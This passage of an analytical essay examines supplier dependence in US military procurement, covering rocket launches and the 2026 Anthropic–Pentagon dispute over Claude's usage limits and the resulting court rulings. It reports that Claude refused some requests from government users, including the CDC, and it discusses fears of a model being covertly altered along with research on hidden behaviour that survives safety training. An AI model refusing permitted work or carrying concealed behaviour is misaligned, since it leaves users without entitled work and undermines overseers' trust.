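On this evidence, the government has bought a backup for ULA but not for SpaceX. If it had not helped SpaceX enter the market, it would now have no American rocket able to launch its larger military satellites. If a fault grounded the Falcon 9 this month, ULA and Blue Origin could not fill in for SpaceX. In the earlier formula, r is the chance that the backup works when the government needs it. For Vulcan, r is close to zero until investigators find the rocket's fault and ULA fixes it, and paying ULA more would not raise it quickly.

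The case for a second supplier now rests less on accidents than on SpaceX's freedom to turn down missions, retire the Falcon 9 or repeat Musk's threat to withdraw a spacecraft. The Falcon 9 is reliable and flies more than a hundred times a year, so faults usually show up quickly, and SpaceX has returned it to service within weeks after its most recent failures. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to most military satellites. If the extra cost of ULA and Blue Origin is around $350 million a year, it is modest beside satellites that can cost $500 million each, though the spending provides protection only once their rockets work.

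The government's access to space has been most at risk when one rocket was replacing another. In the 1980s the government let production of its older rockets wind down before the Shuttle had shown that it could fly often enough. ULA's Atlas V has never lost a mission, but ULA stopped using it for military launches before its replacement, Vulcan, had flown one. The six remaining Atlas Vs are for Boeing's Starliner capsule. SpaceX now plans to replace the Falcon 9 with a rocket that many military satellites do not fit.

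Under the assured access law, a new rocket can count as one of the required two long before it has a track record. The Space Force could reduce the risk by paying to keep an older rocket available while the new one proves itself. It might have bought a reserve of Atlas Vs, for example, although Congress would have had to relax its ban on Russian engines. It could still do something similar with the Falcon 9, by paying SpaceX to keep enough rockets and launch crews until either Vulcan or New Glenn has flown regularly for a year or two. The military would depend on SpaceX for longer, but the Falcon 9 works and the military's satellites already fit it.

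## AI models in the US military

Before the Pentagon began buying AI models, it tried to buy cloud computing from a single company. In July 2018 it opened bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials wanted one winner because they thought several clouds would take longer to set up and make data harder to share.

The Pentagon's decision to award its JEDI cloud contract to a single supplier lost it a bidder and led to years of litigation. Google withdrew in October 2018, partly because of its own principles on the use of AI, and said it would have bid for part of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. Oracle challenged the single award and lost. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had put improper pressure on officials because he disliked Amazon's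 founder, Jeff Bezos. A judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed.

In December 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion in total. They compete for individual orders, so a company that loses one may win the next and has less reason to sue. But engineers often build software around features specific to one company's cloud, and moving it to another can take months. The Pentagon may therefore have four cloud suppliers and still depend on one of them for a particular program.

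### How Claude got there first

Claude is a family of large language models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Such models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks using other programs. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California on a later dispute. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

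In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three of its rivals, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers all its staff AI tools for unclassified work, and 1.3 million people used it in the first five months. But of the platform's original suppliers, only Anthropic also supplied models for the Pentagon's classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

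Adding another model to the classified networks was slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top secret projects. Cloud companies and the Pentagon also test the security and behaviour of each new model before approving it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said he could not simply "turn on a few other models", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

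### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses a target and attacks it without a human deciding to. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

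Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

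Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

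Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

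In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said the Pentagon had realized it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", DefenseScoop reported.

### What each side argued

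Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that a mistake could be fatal. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

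The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools, within limits set by law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

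Michael also pointed to two incidents. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the government would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive talking with another contractor during a military operation questioned the use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier that raises questions during an operation.

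### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and on 25 September the appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The laws they were interpreting are similar but not identical:

| | August ruling | September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
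| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California held that the 2010 law covers hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, such as ending the contract. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Her ruling also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

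In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. On this reading, the law is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

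Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a security risk whenever it can enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the decision treats ordinary licence terms as a threat.

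The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after negotiations failed, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin reasoned that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement was Anthropic's final refusal of the contract terms, so the timing fits both explanations. Lin had better evidence in the Pentagon's own memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press.

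On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The Pentagon could still lawfully exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling had lifted the ban for other agencies.

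### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The Pentagon warned in its memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after handing a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see how people use it. The limits on surveillance and weapons were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

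The appeals court was more concerned with what Anthropic does before delivery, when it trains Claude to follow certain principles. A model trained to avoid harm might refuse a legitimate military task even if nobody at Anthropic intervened. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The incident shows that unwanted refusals can happen, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

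The government also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before handing it over. The Pentagon's tests might miss such a change. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a model can have hidden behaviour that ordinary safety training does not remove. But any AI company could secretly alter its models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands.

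That concession weakens an argument from the appeal. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions also apply to the models the Pentagon bought from Anthropic's rivals, so if unpredictability is the main danger, switching suppliers does little to reduce it.

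### Sole source or single source?

Anthropic was a single source for classified work, but never a sole source, because the wider market had other suppliers. The Pentagon already had contracts with three rival developers, and Hegseth said he had many vendors to choose from.

For a few months, however, the military in effect had a single supplier. In February 2026, Claude was the only leading AI model an officer could use on a classified network. A buyer's own security rules can temporarily limit it to one supplier even in a competitive market. The Pentagon had faced the same problem of dependence when it relied on IBM for secure chips.

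The phase-out orders suggest that some agencies depended on Claude more than others. The personnel office blocked access immediately and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. The first two presumably had alternatives or could do without it for a time.

The Pentagon could have avoided much of this dependence by starting to approve a second model in 2025, when it signed the four contracts. It would have had to pay for the work before knowing whether it would need a backup. Once the dispute began, the Pentagon could not get a second model immediately just by paying for one.

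### Who had leverage?

Anthropic had some leverage because the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if he thought the military needed Claude. The order that ended the relationship still required Anthropic to supply the Pentagon for up to six months.

But Anthropic never threatened to cut off the service, as Musk briefly did with the Dragon spacecraft, and it did not ask for more money. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the existing terms, so this was not hold-up in the usual sense. For the Pentagon, though, the old terms became more restrictive as it found more uses for Claude, and Anthropic refused to change them.

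The government had much more leverage, mostly because the Pentagon could frighten customers that spent far more with Anthropic than it did. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic could survive losing it. But Anthropic told the court that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the dispute.

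The threat worked better than Trump's 2025 threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts, most of which the government could not do without. With AI, officials expected to have replacements within months, so they could act on the threat. Having a choice of suppliers protected the Pentagon from one company's demands, but also made that company easier to punish, lawfully or not.

Such power may eventually reduce the number of suppliers. A company that sells mainly to businesses might turn down a small military contract rather than risk a designation that scares off its other customers. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. So far there is little sign that companies are staying away, since eight signed agreements about two months after Hegseth's announcement. They may have signed because they wanted the work or because they wanted to avoid the treatment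 Anthropic received.

All eight agreements cover lawful operational use. If Anthropic's limits were a useful check on the military, adding suppliers that accept broader terms has weakened it. Supporters of the Pentagon's position would say that Congress and the courts should set such limits, because a company can change its policies without asking voters. But laws change slowly, and Anthropic had complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI.

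### Do eight contracts make eight substitutes?

The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, make leading models that compete directly with Claude. Reflection is a start-up developing open models, which customers can download and run themselves. Nvidia also publishes open models but is best known for the chips most AI developers rely on. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computers that run other companies' models, though Microsoft and Amazon also make some models.

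An Oracle data centre can run AI models, but it cannot replace Claude. For the most demanding work, the agreements gave the Pentagon about three direct alternatives, with open models as a further option. That is a large improvement on relying on one supplier. But DefenseScoop could not establish in May whether all eight companies had approval to operate on the classified networks, and the Pentagon could not use a model there in an emergency if it was still waiting for approval.

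When the Pentagon replaces a model, engineers must also rewrite instructions and repeat tests, because the new model may answer the same questions differently. For example, if an analyst's software uses Claude to pull names out of intercepted messages, a replacement might miss names that Claude would have caught. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Changing the model inside a classified targeting system would probably take longer.

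Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told Washington Technology that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with "four model providers". He expects different models to be best at writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and choosing targets. Oracle would profit from such a market, but the prediction is plausible. If it is right, the Pentagon could have four suppliers and still depend on just one for each task. To have backups, it would need to test at least two models on every important task, even if the second is slightly worse.

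The models may also share a cloud. Suppose a model is unavailable 1% of the time and the cloud that runs it is unavailable 1% of the time. With one model, users have no service about 2% of the time. Adding a second model on the same cloud reduces this only to about 1%, because a cloud failure stops both. If the second model ran on a separate cloud and their failures were independent, users would have no service about 0.04% of the time.

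Full independence is hard to achieve because OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and most developers depend on Nvidia's chips. A chip shortage could prevent the Pentagon from expanding its use of any model in a war, though it would not stop models already running. Google is more independent because it has its own cloud and AI chips.

The Pentagon already relies on SpaceX for rocket launches and satellite communications, so another quarrel with Musk could now affect its supply of AI as well. A second AI supplier gives less protection if its owner is also the main supplier of something else.

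### Mythos as a test

On 7 April, during the dispute, Anthropic announced a plan to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It briefed senior officials and gave some government agencies access. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a security risk.

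Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its products. The government could reply that the two uses carry different risks. Engineers can check a software weakness that Mythos reports before acting on it, whereas a commander using AI in a battle may not have time to check its output. That would be a good reason to keep Claude out of some systems, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to ban it everywhere.

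In August, three months after the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic, a company it was fighting in court. Officials would have had little reason to continue if they had thought another company's model was just as good at this work. This suggests that Anthropic offered something the government could not easily get from the other suppliers, at least for a time.

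A small difference in ability between AI models may matter more in cybersecurity than in many other kinds of military work. An air force can fly with the second-best engine, but if a defender's second-best model misses a weakness that an attacker's model finds, the attacker may get in. For such tasks, the Pentagon might need access to the best model as well as a backup.

Michael nevertheless said in early September that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

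### Why AI is easier to buy from several suppliers

A government that wants a second supplier of rockets or engines has to pay for another factory, and the first supplier's costs fall more slowly because it builds fewer units. An AI model is expensive to develop, but copying it costs almost nothing, so the Pentagon can divide its work between two models without making either much more expensive to produce. The added cost of a second model is mainly for security checks, testing and computers.

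Commercial customers also pay for most of the development of AI models, so the Pentagon does not have to keep OpenAI or Google in business with regular orders, as it does with the shipyards that build submarines. A second supplier is therefore much easier to justify on cost for AI than for submarines.

AI companies catch up with one another quickly. OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results on many tests. A government that dislikes its AI supplier's terms may have to wait only months for a comparable product, whereas a new rocket takes years to develop.

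This speed also makes it harder to keep a backup current. If the Pentagon takes nine months to approve a model and a better one appears every six months, its approved backup will always be out of date. In that case, faster testing may help more than another contract.

In the earlier formula for the value of a backup, s is the share of lost supply that the backup can replace. For AI, s can be close to 1, because one company can copy its model onto every suitable computer the Pentagon has. But r, the chance that the backup works when needed, will be low if the second model has a contract but no approval, or if nobody has tried it on the work it would have to do. The Pentagon can raise r by giving both models some of the work every day.

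### Changes after delivery

Most businesses use AI models that run on the developer's computers or on a commercial cloud. The developer can change the safeguards, withdraw an old version or revise its terms of use, whereas an engine maker cannot alter an engine that is already in an aircraft. Customers may notice a change only when their software starts to behave differently.

The Pentagon has more control on classified networks, where it decides when to install a new version of a model and the installed version stays the same. The developer's leverage comes from the contract and from supplying the next version. SpaceX has more leverage with Starlink because it runs the network and can stop the service. If the Pentagon were legally entitled to keep its copy of a model, it could continue using it during a dispute, though the model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

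Such rights are easiest to obtain before the buyer depends on the product, as the Army found when it bought technical data for its armoured vehicles. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI systems in August 2025 and was in dispute with Anthropic within five months. By then the military had been using Claude for more than a year. If officials had insisted on "any lawful use" when they first chose a model for classified work, Anthropic could have refused, and they could have begun approving another company's model then.

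Open models offer further protection because the Pentagon can keep a copy and modify it without the developer's help. They have usually been less capable than the best closed models, and the Pentagon would need its own engineers to maintain them. But even an older open model could translate documents or summarise reports while officials negotiated with a supplier or waited for a replacement.
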